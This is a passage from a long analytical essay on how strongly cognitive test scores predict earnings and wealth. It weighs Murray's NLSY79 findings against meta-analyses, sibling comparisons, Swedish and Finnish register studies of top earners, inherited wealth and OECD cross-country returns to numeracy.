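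The tenth of people with the highest test scores earned 55% more than average, while the best-paid tenth earned 200% more than average. If scores determined pay, the two groups would be the same people, so this gap supports the critics.

The size of the premium still matters for policy. Dickens and colleagues, though critics of Herrnstein and Murray, took the pair's most cautious estimate of the value of an IQ point, $232 a year, and applied it to early childhood programmes that produced a lasting gain of about 3 points. The result is $696 a year, a real return of more than 5% on the $5,400 cost of a place in Head Start, the federal preschool programme. The calculation assumes that a point gained in preschool raises later earnings by as much as the earnings gap between adults whose scores differ by a point, which the survey does not establish.

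Murray and his critics used data on the same people, so the similarity of their figures offers only limited reassurance. *The NELS Curve*, which repeats the analyses of *The Bell Curve* on a different survey, points out that all the earlier replications had relied on the NLSY. The National Research Council's *Transitions in Work and Learning* (1997) reports that test scores generally explain little more than 10 to 20% of the variance in earnings or job performance.

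### Results from other samples

The relationship is weaker when studies are pooled in a meta-analysis. Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, reprints his 2007 meta-analysis of Western countries, which uses mostly American data. It includes only studies in which people took a test at least three years before researchers recorded their income. Across 31 samples with 58,758 people, the correlation between intelligence and income was 0.20 after correction for measurement error. In the 15 most suitable samples, where people took the test before age 19 and researchers recorded their income after age 29, it was 0.23. On that estimate, scores explain about 5% of the variance in income, roughly a third of what Murray and the Brookings economists found. Scores correlate much more strongly with education (0.56) and occupation (0.45).

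Age explains some of the difference. When Strenze grouped the samples by age, the correlation was practically zero for incomes at 20 to 24, then 0.20 at 25 to 29, 0.27 at 30 to 34 and 0.31 at 35 to 39. A future surgeon is still a student at 22, when a classmate who left school at 18 has been earning for four years. Past 40 the correlation was about 0.24, although few samples included people that old. The NLSY79 respondents were therefore close to the age of peak correlation in 1993. Murray expected that year's earnings gaps to grow much larger over the next ten or fifteen years, since professionals' pay peaks late. The pooled results don't refute his forecast, because dollar gaps can widen while a correlation stays flat, but they do suggest that IQ stops becoming a better predictor of income somewhere around 40.

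The correlation also varies between samples by more than chance would produce. Strenze estimates that the underlying correlation in the most suitable studies ranges from about 0.10 to 0.35, so Murray's 0.37 is at the high end.

An earlier pooled estimate is lower still. Osborne Groves, Gintis and Bowles (2001), in *The Determinants of Earnings*, assembled 65 estimates from 24 studies. On average, a test score one SD higher was associated with income 0.15 SDs higher, or about 7% higher wages. Strenze objects that some samples contributed several estimates, and that the figures came from regressions that already included other predictors of income. The second objection matters more here, because it means that the 7% and the Brookings economists' 30% measure different things. The 7% is the wage premium for ability after the original researchers controlled for other factors of their choosing,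 while the 30% is the average gap between people who differ in many ways besides IQ.

Strenze also reports a 2005 meta-analysis by Ng and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and salary. The analysis used eight samples, which came more from particular organisations and occupations than from the general population.

All these studies reduce a person's ability to a single number, which may lose information. PsyPost's *Specific cognitive skills rival general intelligence in predicting socioeconomic success* reports research by Tobias Edwards and others on people's relative strengths and weaknesses, such as being better with words than with shapes. These specific abilities were at least a third as important as general intelligence for social and economic standing. A full set of test results could therefore predict more than the total score does, though hardly enough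 to raise the share of variance explained from 5% or 15% to more than half.

### Comparing brothers and sisters

No index of parental status can include everything about a child's home. Comparing siblings avoids this problem, because the things they share, such as their parents' money and their neighbourhood, cannot explain why one earns more than the other.

Murray found 2,859 pairs of full siblings in the NLSY79 who had lived with both parents at least until the younger was seven. In 1,074 of the pairs, one sibling had an IQ in the middle band and the other did not. The middle-band siblings had median earnings of $22,000, and the table shows what their brothers and sisters earned.

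| IQ of the other sibling | Average IQ gap | Gap in schooling | Median gap in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and above | +21.8 | +1.9 years | +$11,500 |
| 110–119 | +11.8 | +1.3 years | +$4,000 |
| 80–89 | −11.2 | −0.8 years | −$5,000 |
| Below 80 | −21.1 | −1.6 years | −$9,750 |

These are large differences between people who grew up in the same house. In 88% of the 228 pairs where only one sibling had a bachelor's degree, the graduate was the higher scorer. Time worked accounts for some of the gap at the bottom. The lowest-scoring siblings worked almost ten weeks a year less than their brothers and sisters in the middle band, but that difference nearly vanished when both siblings had been in the labour force all year.

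Murray then used everyone in the sibling sample to estimate the value of an IQ point in two ways. The estimate was $446 when he treated them as unrelated people and controlled for the index of parental status, and $453 when he compared siblings with each other. If the index had missed an important family advantage that raised both scores and pay, the sibling estimate should have been clearly lower.

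The idea of comparing siblings in the survey came from *A Reanalysis of The Bell Curve*, by two of the book's critics, Korenman and Winship (1995). In Murray's account of their results, a higher IQ went with $5,548 more in earnings among year-round workers with the usual control, and $5,317 more between siblings. The sibling figure has a standard error of $852, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about $3,600 to $7,000, a range that includes an advantage a quarter smaller than the usual method's estimate. The IQ coefficient for years of schooling, which is estimated much more precisely, did fall by about a quarter, from 0.59 to 0.45. Murray calls such differences fractional, which seems to understate them.

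Errors in the test bias the estimate in the opposite direction, and the bias is larger in sibling comparisons. Suppose that 83% of the variance in scores reflects lasting differences and the rest is luck on the day (0.83 is the average reliability that Strenze uses for intelligence tests), and that siblings' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Siblings share much of their real ability but none of their luck, so only (0.83 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 66% of the variance in the gap between their scores is real. Test error would therefore shrink the estimated effect of IQ by about a third in a sibling comparison, against 17% in a simple comparison of unrelated people. The sibling estimate was no lower than the other, which, if anything, supports Murray.

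Siblings also differ in things besides IQ, such as their friends and teachers, and one may have had a serious illness. If the illness lowered both a boy's score and his later pay, the comparison counts the lost pay as an effect of IQ. Murray mentions such differences and says that many of their sources are still mysterious, but he uses them to argue that there is little social policy can change. These differences are equally a reason to doubt that the whole $453 is a payment for ability.

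### How much parents matter

Korenman and Winship nevertheless concluded that family background was at least as important as IQ for success in adulthood, and perhaps more so. This is consistent with the sibling results, because comparing siblings cancels out everything they share. The method can show that IQ matters within families, but not how much family background matters. Murray accepts this, and says that growing up rich or with two parents might still have large effects on earnings.

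Korenman and Winship dispute *The Bell Curve*'s claim that IQ matters more than parental status. They object that the book's index of parental status leaves out important parts of family background, such as whether a child was living with a single parent at 14. Parental status is also hard to measure. Strenze puts the average reliability of children's reports at about 0.80 for their father's education but only 0.51 for their parents' income. When a regression includes one factor measured well and a related one measured badly, it tends to attribute some of the second factor's effect to the first.

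Murray replies that the index may exaggerate the effect of the home, because parents' income partly reflects their IQ, which they pass on to their children through genes as well as upbringing. Adding more family variables would then increase the bias. Both biases are probably present, and which is larger can't be determined from a survey of children raised by their own parents. Murray also cites an analysis in which David Rowe and colleagues attribute most of the inequality in education and income among the survey's siblings to genes. But genes can affect income through health or personality as well as intelligence, a point that Strenze credits to Bowles and Gintis.

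A more basic objection is that AFQT scores are probably better markers of family background than of intelligence. *The intergenerational transmission of "intelligence"* (1999) reached this conclusion after reworking *The Bell Curve*'s analysis of children's test scores and finding, contrary to the book, that the scores had a significant positive relationship with socioeconomic status. The sibling results count against the idea that AFQT scores reflect only family background, since two children of the same parents can have very different scores and then very different earnings.

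Other samples do not support the three-to-one ratio that Murray found for earnings. Strenze looked at 12 samples with both test scores and an index of parental status. The two predicted income about equally well in seven samples, IQ did significantly better in two, and parental status did significantly better in three. IQ had a clearer lead in predicting occupation, doing significantly better in seven of 14 samples and significantly worse in none.

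Murray ended the monograph by asking how unequal earnings would be if every child had a good start. The survey included 3,908 people who had lived with both biological parents until at least age seven and whose parents had not been in the poorest quarter in 1978–79. Murray called them the "utopian sample" and compared them with the full survey. In the middle IQ band, 19% had a bachelor's degree, against 16% in the full survey. Median earnings in the top band were $38,000, against $36,000 in the full survey, and in the bottom band $11,000, against $7,500. Murray concluded that America would still have extremely large inequalities however well social policy worked. The Wilson Quarterly's *The IQ Obstacle* summarises a 2002 version of the exercise, with 733 pairs of siblings from advantaged homes, in which he reached a similar conclusion.

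A ratio of 3.5 to 1 between the top and bottom bands is large, but it is much smaller than 4.8 to 1. People in the bottom band also earned 47% more than in the full survey, so it would be strange to call the result a failure. The comparison also understates the value of a good start. The full survey includes the utopian sample, so that sample is partly compared with itself. More seriously, the table compares people in the same IQ band. If a better home raised a child's IQ from 85 to 95, the child would move to a higher band and the table would miss the gain. On the other hand, couples who stay together and earn a decent living may also pass on useful traits, so giving every family the same income would not necessarily give every child the same advantage.

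### Schooling raises both scores and pay

Schooling raises both test scores and pay, so part of the apparent effect of ability on pay may be an effect of schooling.

It is hard to measure how much schooling raises scores, because cleverer students choose to stay in school longer. Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth (2012), in *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills*, avoided this problem by using records from Sweden, where almost all men had to take a set of tests at about 18 before military service. The military assigned each man's test date using only his date of birth, parish and expected year of finishing school. Among men who matched on all three, chance determined whether they took the tests after a long stretch of lessons or after a summer holiday.

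Ten more days of school raised scores by 1.1% of an SD on a test of synonyms and 0.8% on a test of technical comprehension. Over a 180-day school year, the gain on the synonyms test comes to about a fifth of an SD, or 3 IQ points. Days out of school had almost no effect on either score. The effect of schooling was similar for students with good and bad grades and for those with more and less educated parents. Scores on tests of logic and spatial reasoning did not rise with schooling, though they rose a little with age. The men were all in the twelfth grade of the academic track, so the results may not apply to people who leave school earlier.

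The AFQT tests vocabulary, reading and mathematics, so it probably resembles the Swedish tests on which schooling raised scores. The timing of the test in the NLSY79 adds to this problem, because some respondents took it at 16 and others at 23. Murray scaled the scores separately for each year of birth, which removes the average advantage of being older but not the advantage that a 22-year-old finishing college has over a 22-year-old who left school at 18. If four years of college raised scores at the Swedish rate, which nobody has shown, that advantage would be 12 IQ points. This may be one reason Strenze found a higher correlation with income, 0.33, in the samples that took the test at 19 to 23.

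Researchers can address this by comparing people with the same amount of schooling, but doing so leaves out part of the effect they want to measure. If a girl's ability gets her into medical school and she goes on to earn a doctor's salary, her ability has raised her income through her degree.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that one more SD of early ability raises log pay by 0.10 directly and also leads to one more year of schooling, and that each year of schooling raises log pay by 0.08. The total effect of ability is 0.18. People's schooling also varies by an SD of 1.5 years for reasons that have nothing to do with ability, such as living near a college. Finally, each year of schooling before the test raises the score by 0.2 SDs. A researcher who doesn't know any of this would get the following estimates for one SD of test score:

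| When people took the test | Ignoring schooling | Holding schooling constant |
|---|---|---|
| Before the schooling | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| After the schooling | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Estimates that ignore schooling measure the effect of ability on pay correctly if people took the test early enough, but overstate it if they took the test late. Holding schooling constant understates the effect in both cases. With these numbers, the understatement is larger than the overstatement, so the 7% from regressions with many controls is probably too low an estimate of the total effect of ability on pay. It may be a fair estimate of what employers pay for ability beyond the qualifications they can see.

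Comparing people with the same schooling can also mean comparing clever people who have some disadvantage with less clever people who have some compensating strength. In Murray's sibling data, when neither sibling had a bachelor's degree, those with IQs of 110 to 119 had slightly less prestigious jobs than their brothers and sisters in the middle IQ band. This doesn't show that an extra 12 IQ points is useless without a degree. Half the people in the 110 to 119 band had finished college, and those who hadn't may have had other traits that held them back, as Murray suggests. Likewise, someone of average IQ who finishes college is probably unusually persistent.

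Schooling does raise pay independently of ability. Dickens and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger, who used the fact that American school-leaving laws force children born at certain times of year to stay in school longer than others. An extra compulsory year raised earnings by 7 to 10%. At that rate, the 1.9 extra years of education that Murray's highest-scoring siblings received would be worth 14 to 20% more pay, but they earned about 52% more than their middle-band siblings. The whole gap is hard to attribute to extra years of schooling, though better colleges and more lucrative degrees might account for some of the rest.

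### Other traits and effort on the test

Surveys that include test scores usually contain much less information about character. Osborne Groves and colleagues argue that attitudes to risk, hard work, patience and the ability to adapt to new conditions all affect earnings. If able people also tend to be more patient, a regression that leaves out patience will overstate the effect of ability on earnings. However, personality questionnaires have not predicted income very well. Strenze reports correlations of 0.10 for extroversion, 0.07 for conscientiousness and −0.12 for neuroticism, all weaker than the correlation for intelligence. Either these traits matter less than people think or questionnaires measure them poorly. I.Q. tests have the advantage that it is hard to fake a high score.

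People can easily score below their ability on an intelligence test. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (2011) combined experiments on 2,008 people in which researchers randomly chose who would get a reward for doing well. The rewards raised scores, so some people had not been trying their hardest without them. The paper also finds evidence that the link between IQ scores and later success is not purely an effect of intellectual ability.

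Most of the young people who took the AFQT for the NLSY79 had little to gain from a good score. A bored 17-year-old who guessed the answers on the last page would have scored below his ability. If he was equally careless at work ten years later, researchers using the survey would attribute his low pay to low intelligence. If he was only bored that morning, his score is a measurement error, and such errors make ability appear to affect earnings less than it does.

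## Top earners and wealth

American surveys include too few very rich people to show whether the largest incomes go to the people with the highest cognitive ability. Sweden and Finland have better data because both countries conscripted most young men, gave them ability tests and kept registers of what everyone later earned.

### The Swedish plateau

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the conscription test scores of 59,387 Swedish men, tested at 18 or 19, with their average wages over 11 years centred on age 40. Using an 11-year average reduces the effect of a single large bonus or bad year. They examined how able the men at each level of pay were, whereas most studies examine how much able people earn.

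Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, which roughly the top tenth of earners exceeded. Above that, it levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. Men in the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them, although Linköping University (2023) reports that they earned twice as much as men in the next two percentiles. Ability also levelled off among the most prestigious occupations, such as doctors, judges, professors and members of parliament, but less sharply.

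The plateau is stronger evidence than the dip, because the top 1% contains only about 594 men, and chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 0.1 SDs between two groups of that size.

Keuschnigg and colleagues conclude that, judged by cognitive ability, men with extraordinary wages are no more deserving than men who earn half as much. The University of Amsterdam (2023) quotes the view that luck and social background probably play a major role, but adds that the study covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills.

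### How luck can hide ability at the top

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 men, 1,000 have high cognitive ability. Half of these men and a tenth of the others get good jobs that pay €60,000 a year, and everyone else earns €30,000. High-ability men then hold 500 of the 1,400 good jobs, or 36%. If luck unrelated to ability doubles the pay of one in ten men in good jobs, 140 men earn €120,000, and 50 of them, again 36%, have high ability. The top group therefore earns twice as much as the group below it without being more able.

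The able share dips in the top group if luck can also lift men from the bottom. If one in a hundred of the men on €30,000 jumps straight to €120,000, another 5 able men and 81 others join the top group, and its able share falls to 55 out of 226, or 24%.

Ability still pays well in this example. Before those last jumps, the able men earn €48,000 on average and the others €33,600. The able men are also five times as likely as the others to reach €120,000. Ability can therefore plateau among top earners even when the return to ability across the whole workforce, which is the subject of Murray's claim, is high.

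Keuschnigg and colleagues drew on a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which luck accumulates. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains that simulated people go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. Extremely skilled people succeed nearly every time, so early luck helps them little. Moderately skilled people gain more from it, and because there are far more of them, they outnumber the extremely skilled among the biggest winners.

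Ordinary luck does not produce a plateau. If ability and luck both follow bell curves and add up to the logarithm of pay, average ability keeps rising with log pay even at the top, and a larger role for luck only makes the slope gentler. With a correlation of 0.4 between ability and log pay, close to the one Murray found for earnings, men at the 90th percentile of pay would average 0.5 SDs above the mean in ability, and men in the top 1% would average 1.1. Luck could produce a plateau only if it were rare and large or built on itself. Alternatively, the best-paid jobs may reward something other than ability, such as ambition or a well-connected father.

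### Finland has no plateau

Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish records and got a different result for top earners. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves are very similar. In both countries, average ability is nearly flat across the lower-paid 40% of men and then rises. In Finland, however, it keeps rising within the top tenth, and the gaps in average ability between neighbouring pay percentiles widen towards the top. On average, Finnish men at the 80th percentile of pay had scored at about the 60th percentile on the test, those at the 90th at about the 68th, and those in the top 1% at about the 80th.

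The bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.4 predicts test percentiles of 60, 65 and 78 for these three groups. The upper half of the Finnish labour market therefore looks much as it would with ordinary luck and no special effect at the top. The model does worse in the lower half, where it predicts a steady decline in ability that the data don't show.

The two studies differ in several ways that might explain the disagreement.

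| | Sweden (Keuschnigg and colleagues) | Finland (Terviö) |
|---|---|---|
| Men with 11 years of pay | 59,387 | 336,000 |
| Measure of pay | Wages | Wages and income from self-employment |
| Highest wages | Recorded in full | Replaced by the median of the top 1% |
| When men took the test | Before military service | In the first weeks of service |
| Test score | Nine-point scale | Nine-point scale and a finer score |
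| Ability in the top tenth by pay | Flat, with a slight dip in the top 1% | Rises more and more steeply |

Terviö averaged ability at each level of pay, as the Swedish study did, and then averaged pay at each level of ability. Both curves got steeper near the top, so the direction of averaging is not the cause.

A test ceiling is also an unlikely explanation. The nine-point scale puts everyone more than about 1.75 SDs above the mean into one band, so it doesn't distinguish very able men from exceptional ones. But Terviö found almost the same curve with the nine-point scale as with the finer score.

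The treatment of the highest wages also cannot explain why Finland has no plateau, because replacing them with a single figure would tend to flatten the Finnish curve. Leaving out self-employment income made little difference. Business owners in both countries may be able to take dividends or let the firm's value grow instead of paying themselves wages. If the ablest Swedish owners did this more than the ablest Finnish ones, they would be missing from the top of the Swedish wage data. Terviö suggests studying how each country separates earnings from capital income, but has no evidence that this explains the difference.

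The timing of the test might matter because the Swedish scores include men who never served. Some future top earners may have put little effort into a test for an army they hoped to avoid. The Finnish data lack such men but cover about 85% of top earners. To lower the average by 0.3 SDs, the missing 15% would have to score 2 SDs below the rest, which is hard to believe.

Another difference is that the Swedish sample included only men who joined the labour force between 1991 and 2003, according to the rule quoted by Wash Park Prophet (2023), a lawyer's blog. A man who took the test at 18 in 1977 was about 32 in 1991, so he would qualify only if he started late by the study's definition. Late starters could include surgeons as well as men with troubled careers, and it isn't obvious why including them would flatten only the top of the curve.

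Terviö calls the disagreement between the Finnish and Swedish studies a mystery. The Finnish study has nearly six times as many men and more checks on the shape of the curve. However, it is a short note that Terviö labels a very preliminary first draft, while the Swedish study was published in a sociology journal. It is unclear from the two studies whether ability stops mattering among the very highest earners.

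The studies do agree that top earners are well above average in ability, but that most are not among the most able. Even in Finland, where the link between ability and income is strongest at the top, only 29% of the best-paid 1% scored in the highest of nine ability bands.

### Other reasons for very high pay

A plateau in test scores doesn't prove that the top earners were lucky, since some may have reached the top through leadership rather than reasoning. The Finnish army also gave conscripts a questionnaire of 218 yes-or-no questions on traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Terviö found that these scores rise with pay in much the same way as ability does. The two tests correlate at only 0.41, which is too weak to explain the similarity. In Rosen's superstar markets, pay can also double with a barely visible difference in talent.

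Pay in finance has risen a great deal, and one explanation is that banks came to need cleverer people. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) tested this in *Since you're so rich, you must be really smart*, using Swedish data on cognitive and non-cognitive ability. They found no evidence that talent in finance had improved, either on average or among the most talented. Computers transformed finance over the same decades, so this finding weakens the assumption that high pay in a technical field must be a reward for intelligence.

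### Does intelligence make people wealthy?

Wages are only part of what rich people receive. Wealth, or net worth, is what a person owns minus what they owe, and it brings in dividends, rent and capital gains whether or not the owner works.

Zagorsky (2007), in *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?*, studied 7,403 members of the NLSY79, who were in their forties by the 2004 interviews. With various other factors held constant, each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) gives the lower figure as $202. For two people with IQs of 100 and 130, the income difference is between about $6,000 and $18,500 a year. However, Zagorsky found no distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth.

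Some people with high IQs also had money trouble. Among those scoring above 125, 6% had reached the limit on a credit card and 11% had missed bill payments. The share who had reached their card limit was highest, at 12.1%, around an IQ of 90, and was 7.7% among people at 75 or below. This may be because lenders give people with very low scores fewer chances to borrow.

Zagorsky's conclusion that intelligence "is not a factor for explaining wealth" goes further than the evidence. According to Scientific American, he held education and job status constant, among other factors. As with pay, this leaves out whatever ability adds to wealth by helping people get better degrees and jobs.

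Education seems to build wealth. In *Wealth, savings, and returns over the life cycle*, Girshina (2019) found that education had a large and lasting effect on wealth in Sweden. She compared siblings and used a reform of compulsory schooling to separate this effect from those of family background and ability. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that in Zagorsky's results, each additional year of schooling beyond a certain point was associated with more than $2,200 in extra net worth, and divorce with a loss of over $28,000.

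Measuring wealth in dollars also makes any relationship with intelligence hard to detect, because a few large fortunes can distort a group's average. Suppose 100 people of high intelligence have $143,000 each, while 99 people of average intelligence have $100,000 each and one more has $5 million. The average-intelligence group then has a mean wealth $6,000 higher, though 99 of its 100 members are poorer than everyone in the other group. A similar effect may explain why Zagorsky found a higher average net worth at an IQ of 105 than at 110.

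Marks (2022), in *Cognitive Ability Has Powerful, Widespread and Robust Effects on Social Stratification*, used the same survey as Zagorsky but found that ability did predict wealth. At about age 35, one more SD of ability was associated with 43% more wealth, after controlling for family background, education and occupation. In the NLSY97, a later survey of people who were young in 1997, the figure was 25%. Because these are percentage differences, a single large fortune affects them less. Both figures exclude people whose debts equal or exceed their assets, and Marks studied people about ten years younger than Zagorsky did. Zagorsky's null result therefore looks fragile, but a survey that can yield either a 43% difference or none is not a firm basis for either conclusion.

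British data suggest that childhood cognitive ability is modestly related to adult income and savings. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, followed 5,858 people born in the same week of 1970. Ability at age 10 had a correlation of 0.21 with household income at 46 and 0.13 with savings, so it predicted about 4.4% of the variance in income and 1.7% of the variance in savings. Parents' income when the child was 10 predicted savings almost as well (0.12). Savings are only part of wealth, and a few very large balances probably weaken all these correlations. Able children were also more likely to have an investment account as adults (0.22), which matters if it is shares that rise in value.

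Barth, Papageorge and Thom (2020), in *Genetic Endowments and Wealth Inequality*, used a score that combines many genetic differences associated with staying in school longer. Americans with higher scores had more wealth at retirement, and education and labour income did not fully account for the difference. They considered inheritance, among other explanations, and found evidence that skill in complex financial decisions plays a part. The score predicts schooling rather than test performance, so this is indirect evidence about cognitive ability.

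### Inherited wealth

People can also become rich through bequests and gifts from their parents, without earning or saving the money themselves. Adermon, Lindahl and Waldenström (2018) note that few studies have measured how much these transfers contribute to keeping wealth in a family.

Björklund, Roine and Waldenström (2010), in *Intergenerational top income mobility in Sweden*, compared the incomes of 108,277 Swedish men with their fathers' incomes in the 1970s, counting income from capital as well as work. Across the whole sample, a 10% higher income for the father was associated with about 2.6% higher income for the son. Within the richest 0.1% of fathers, the same difference was associated with 9.6% higher income for the son.

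If ability explained this close link, the sons of the richest fathers should have stood out on the conscription test. They did not.

| Father's income | Son's ability score (1–9) | Son's yearly income | Son's net worth | Son's financial assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 90% | 5.1 | 289 | 311 | 113 |
| 90th–95th percentile | 6.3 | 394 | 647 | 254 |
| 95th–99th percentile | 6.5 | 452 | 944 | 363 |
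| Top 1%, except the top 0.1% | 6.7 | 581 | 2,575 | 1,537 |
| Top 0.1% | 6.3 | 1,498 | 6,387 | 2,853 |

*Group averages. Money is in thousands of kronor at 2005 prices.*

The sons' ability rises with their father's income until the last row, where it falls to the level of the second row. Yet the sons in the last row have almost four times the income and ten times the net worth of those in the second. Non-cognitive skills and education don't rise at the very top either, so Björklund and colleagues conclude that wealth is the most likely channel.

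The last row covers only about a hundred families. Eight of the sons (7.3%) reached the top 0.1% themselves, and thirteen ended up in the bottom quarter. In the row above, one son had financial assets of about 746 million kronor, which accounts for half of his group's average. The wealth figures also don't separate inherited wealth from what a man saved out of a high income. When Björklund and colleagues counted only income from work, the link between fathers and sons in the top 0.1% was about half as strong, as we would expect if capital accounts for much of that link.

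### When automation pays the owners

If a machine takes over a task and the savings go into profits, the firm's owners gain, and test scores do not predict well who those owners are. If automation raised the value of everyone's financial assets by 10%, the average son of a father in the bottom 90% in the Swedish data would gain about 11,000 kronor. The average son of a father in the top 0.1% would gain 285,000, or 25 times as much, although the two groups differ in ability by about 0.6 standard deviations. The highest-scoring group, sons of fathers in the rest of the top 1%, would gain an average of 154,000, or about 74,000 if one man with 746 million kronor were excluded.

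Ownership can change hands, however, and new technology creates new owners. Terviö cites research by Aghion and colleagues showing that about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score on the visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median. Some inventors found companies or receive shares in them. Others sign their patents over to an employer and receive a salary, so the profits go to shareholders, who may have inherited their shares.

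Anyone who judged Murray's forecast by total income inequality could therefore consider it correct even if the market paid no more for intelligence than before.

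## Comparisons between countries

Most of the evidence so far comes from the United States and the Nordic countries. Comparing more countries could show whether employers everywhere pay for ability, and whether the amount depends more on technology or on how a country sets wages. Researchers have to estimate the return to ability within each country and then compare the estimates, because putting everyone into one sample gives the wrong answer.

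### Why pooling people from different countries misleads

Income depends heavily on where a person lives. Milanovic's *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2015) used household surveys from 118 countries, mostly from around 2008, and divided each country's population into 100 groups from poorest to richest. A group's country alone predicted 73% of the variation in the logarithm of income, or 66% when countries were weighted by population. About 60% of Chinese people had less than the poorest 1% of Germans, who had about $2,200 a year each, adjusted for prices. The share of world inequality that lies between countries fell from 81% in 1988 to 70% in 2008, and China has become much richer since then.

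Some of that 73% reflects differences between people rather than places, since Germans also had more schooling than Chinese people. In *The Place Premium*, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett tried to isolate the effect of place by comparing migrants in the United States with workers of the same origin, schooling, experience and sex who had stayed at home. They then adjusted for the possibility that migrants are unusually capable. A worker from Bolivia, the median country, could earn 2.7 times as much in the United States as at home, and a worker from Nigeria 8.4 times as much. In a later version, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2016) estimated that the barriers to moving cost the average low-skilled man more than $13,700 a year.

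These effects are far larger than the effect of ability. In the United States, one more SD of numeracy is associated with about 0.28 more in log pay. Moving there from Bolivia multiplies a worker's pay by 2.7, which adds 0.99 to log pay, as much as the difference associated with 3.5 SDs of numeracy among Americans.

Test performance also differs between countries, because schools, health and familiarity with tests do. In the 2023 round of its adult skills survey, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found average literacy scores of 296 in Finland and 258 in the United States. The SD was 55, so the average Finn scored about 0.7 SDs higher than the average American. Countries with higher scores do not always have higher pay. *Wage Inequality and Cognitive Skills* (Broecke, Quintini and Vandeweyer, 2018) uses data from an earlier round, in which Polish workers averaged 267 points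 in numeracy and earned an average of $9.27 an hour, adjusted for prices, while American workers averaged 261 points and $21.52.

Pooling data from different countries can distort the estimated return to ability, as a hypothetical example shows. Two countries have equal populations, and in each, one more SD of ability raises log pay by 0.15. Average pay in the richer country is three times as high, and the average ability score is one SD higher. A researcher who fits a single line to everyone gets a return of 0.34, more than twice the true figure. If the richer country had the lower scores instead, the same method would give −0.10, and higher ability would appear to reduce pay.

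### The return to numeracy in 32 countries

The best data for comparing returns within countries come from the OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). Interviewers visit people aged 16 to 65 at home, ask about their work and pay, and test their literacy, numeracy and problem solving. The numeracy tasks are practical. One SD in numeracy scores is about twice the difference between pupils in lower and upper secondary school.

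PIAAC scores reflect IQ less closely than AFQT scores do, because PIAAC tests many people in the middle of their careers instead of near the start. An accountant may be good with numbers partly because she has worked with them for twenty years.

*Returns to skills around the world* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2014) covers the first 23 countries. Among full-time workers aged 35 to 54, an extra standard deviation of numeracy was associated with 18% higher hourly pay on average. The return was between 12% and 15% in eight countries, including all four Nordic ones, and reached 28% in the United States. The return grows until about age 35, so estimates based on early careers understate the lifetime return by about a quarter.

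Two years later Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2016), in *Coping with Change*, added nine countries, which widened the range at both ends.

| Country | Return to one SD of numeracy (log points) | Same, among people with equal schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 45.5 | 22.7 |
| Chile | 38.0 | 14.8 |
| Israel | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Indonesia (Jakarta only) | 24.9 | 6.2 |
| Turkey | 20.2 | 7.7 |
| Slovenia | 19.1 | 7.5 |
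| New Zealand | 18.9 | 12.7 |
| Lithuania | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| Greece | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| Average of all 32 countries | 20.0 | 10.9 |

Singapore's return of 45.5 log points means 58% more pay, since log points and percentages differ noticeably at this size. Part of Singapore's lead arises because numeracy scores vary more there, so one SD is a bigger gap in numeracy than elsewhere. When the same unit of numeracy is used for every country, Singapore's return falls to 35 log points, which is still the highest.

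Comparing people with equal schooling roughly halves the average return to numeracy. Israel then ranks above Chile, and Jakarta drops from fourth place to second from last. In Jakarta, much of the reward for numeracy seems to come with the education that numerate people have, while Israeli employers pay more for numeracy itself.

Ability can strongly affect who earns more even where the return to it is low. Pay varies so little in the Nordic countries that a 13% raise moves a worker past many others, and Hanushek and colleagues note that numeracy has a relatively stronger effect there on a worker's earnings rank than on pay.

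In December 2024, the OECD published the first results of a new PIAAC round, with data from 2022–23. According to the OECD's *Adult numeracy skills*, one more SD of numeracy is now associated with 9% higher hourly wages. This figure probably isn't comparable with the earlier 18%, which comes from mid-career full-time workers and doesn't adjust for schooling. The new figure probably does, since the OECD usually allows for education when it reports the link between skills and wages, and 9% is much closer to the 10.9 log points in the last row of the table.

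The new round also provides evidence on whether less able people are losing jobs rather than pay. The OECD found that people who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy were only about one percentage point more likely to be employed, and that the links between skills, education and employment were weaker than ten years before. If technology had been pushing people with low scores out of work, those links should have become stronger, although staff shortages in 2022 and 2023 may have hidden such an effect.

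### Does faster change raise the return?

If ability raises earnings because it helps people adapt, as Nelson and Phelps suggested, it should raise them most where the economy changes fastest. Hanushek and colleagues tested this in *Coping with Change* by comparing the wage return to numeracy in 31 countries with growth in income per person between 1990 and 2011.

Returns were higher in countries that had grown faster. Growth ranged from 0.7% a year in Japan to 4.7% in Korea, and a difference of that size was associated with a return about 13 log points higher, after allowing for union membership and public employment. This is large compared with the average return of 20 log points. The result held when the researchers compared only people in the same occupation and industry, looked only at Europe, or left out Chile and Singapore.

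This is the most direct international evidence for the adaptation theory, but that theory is about change in general. An economy can grow because it builds factories, attracts foreign investors or moves people off farms, and Hanushek and colleagues deliberately chose overall growth to include all of these. They did not measure computers or automation. Individual countries also fit the pattern only loosely. Korea grew fastest, but its return was only a little above average, while Germany and the United States had higher returns with much slower growth.

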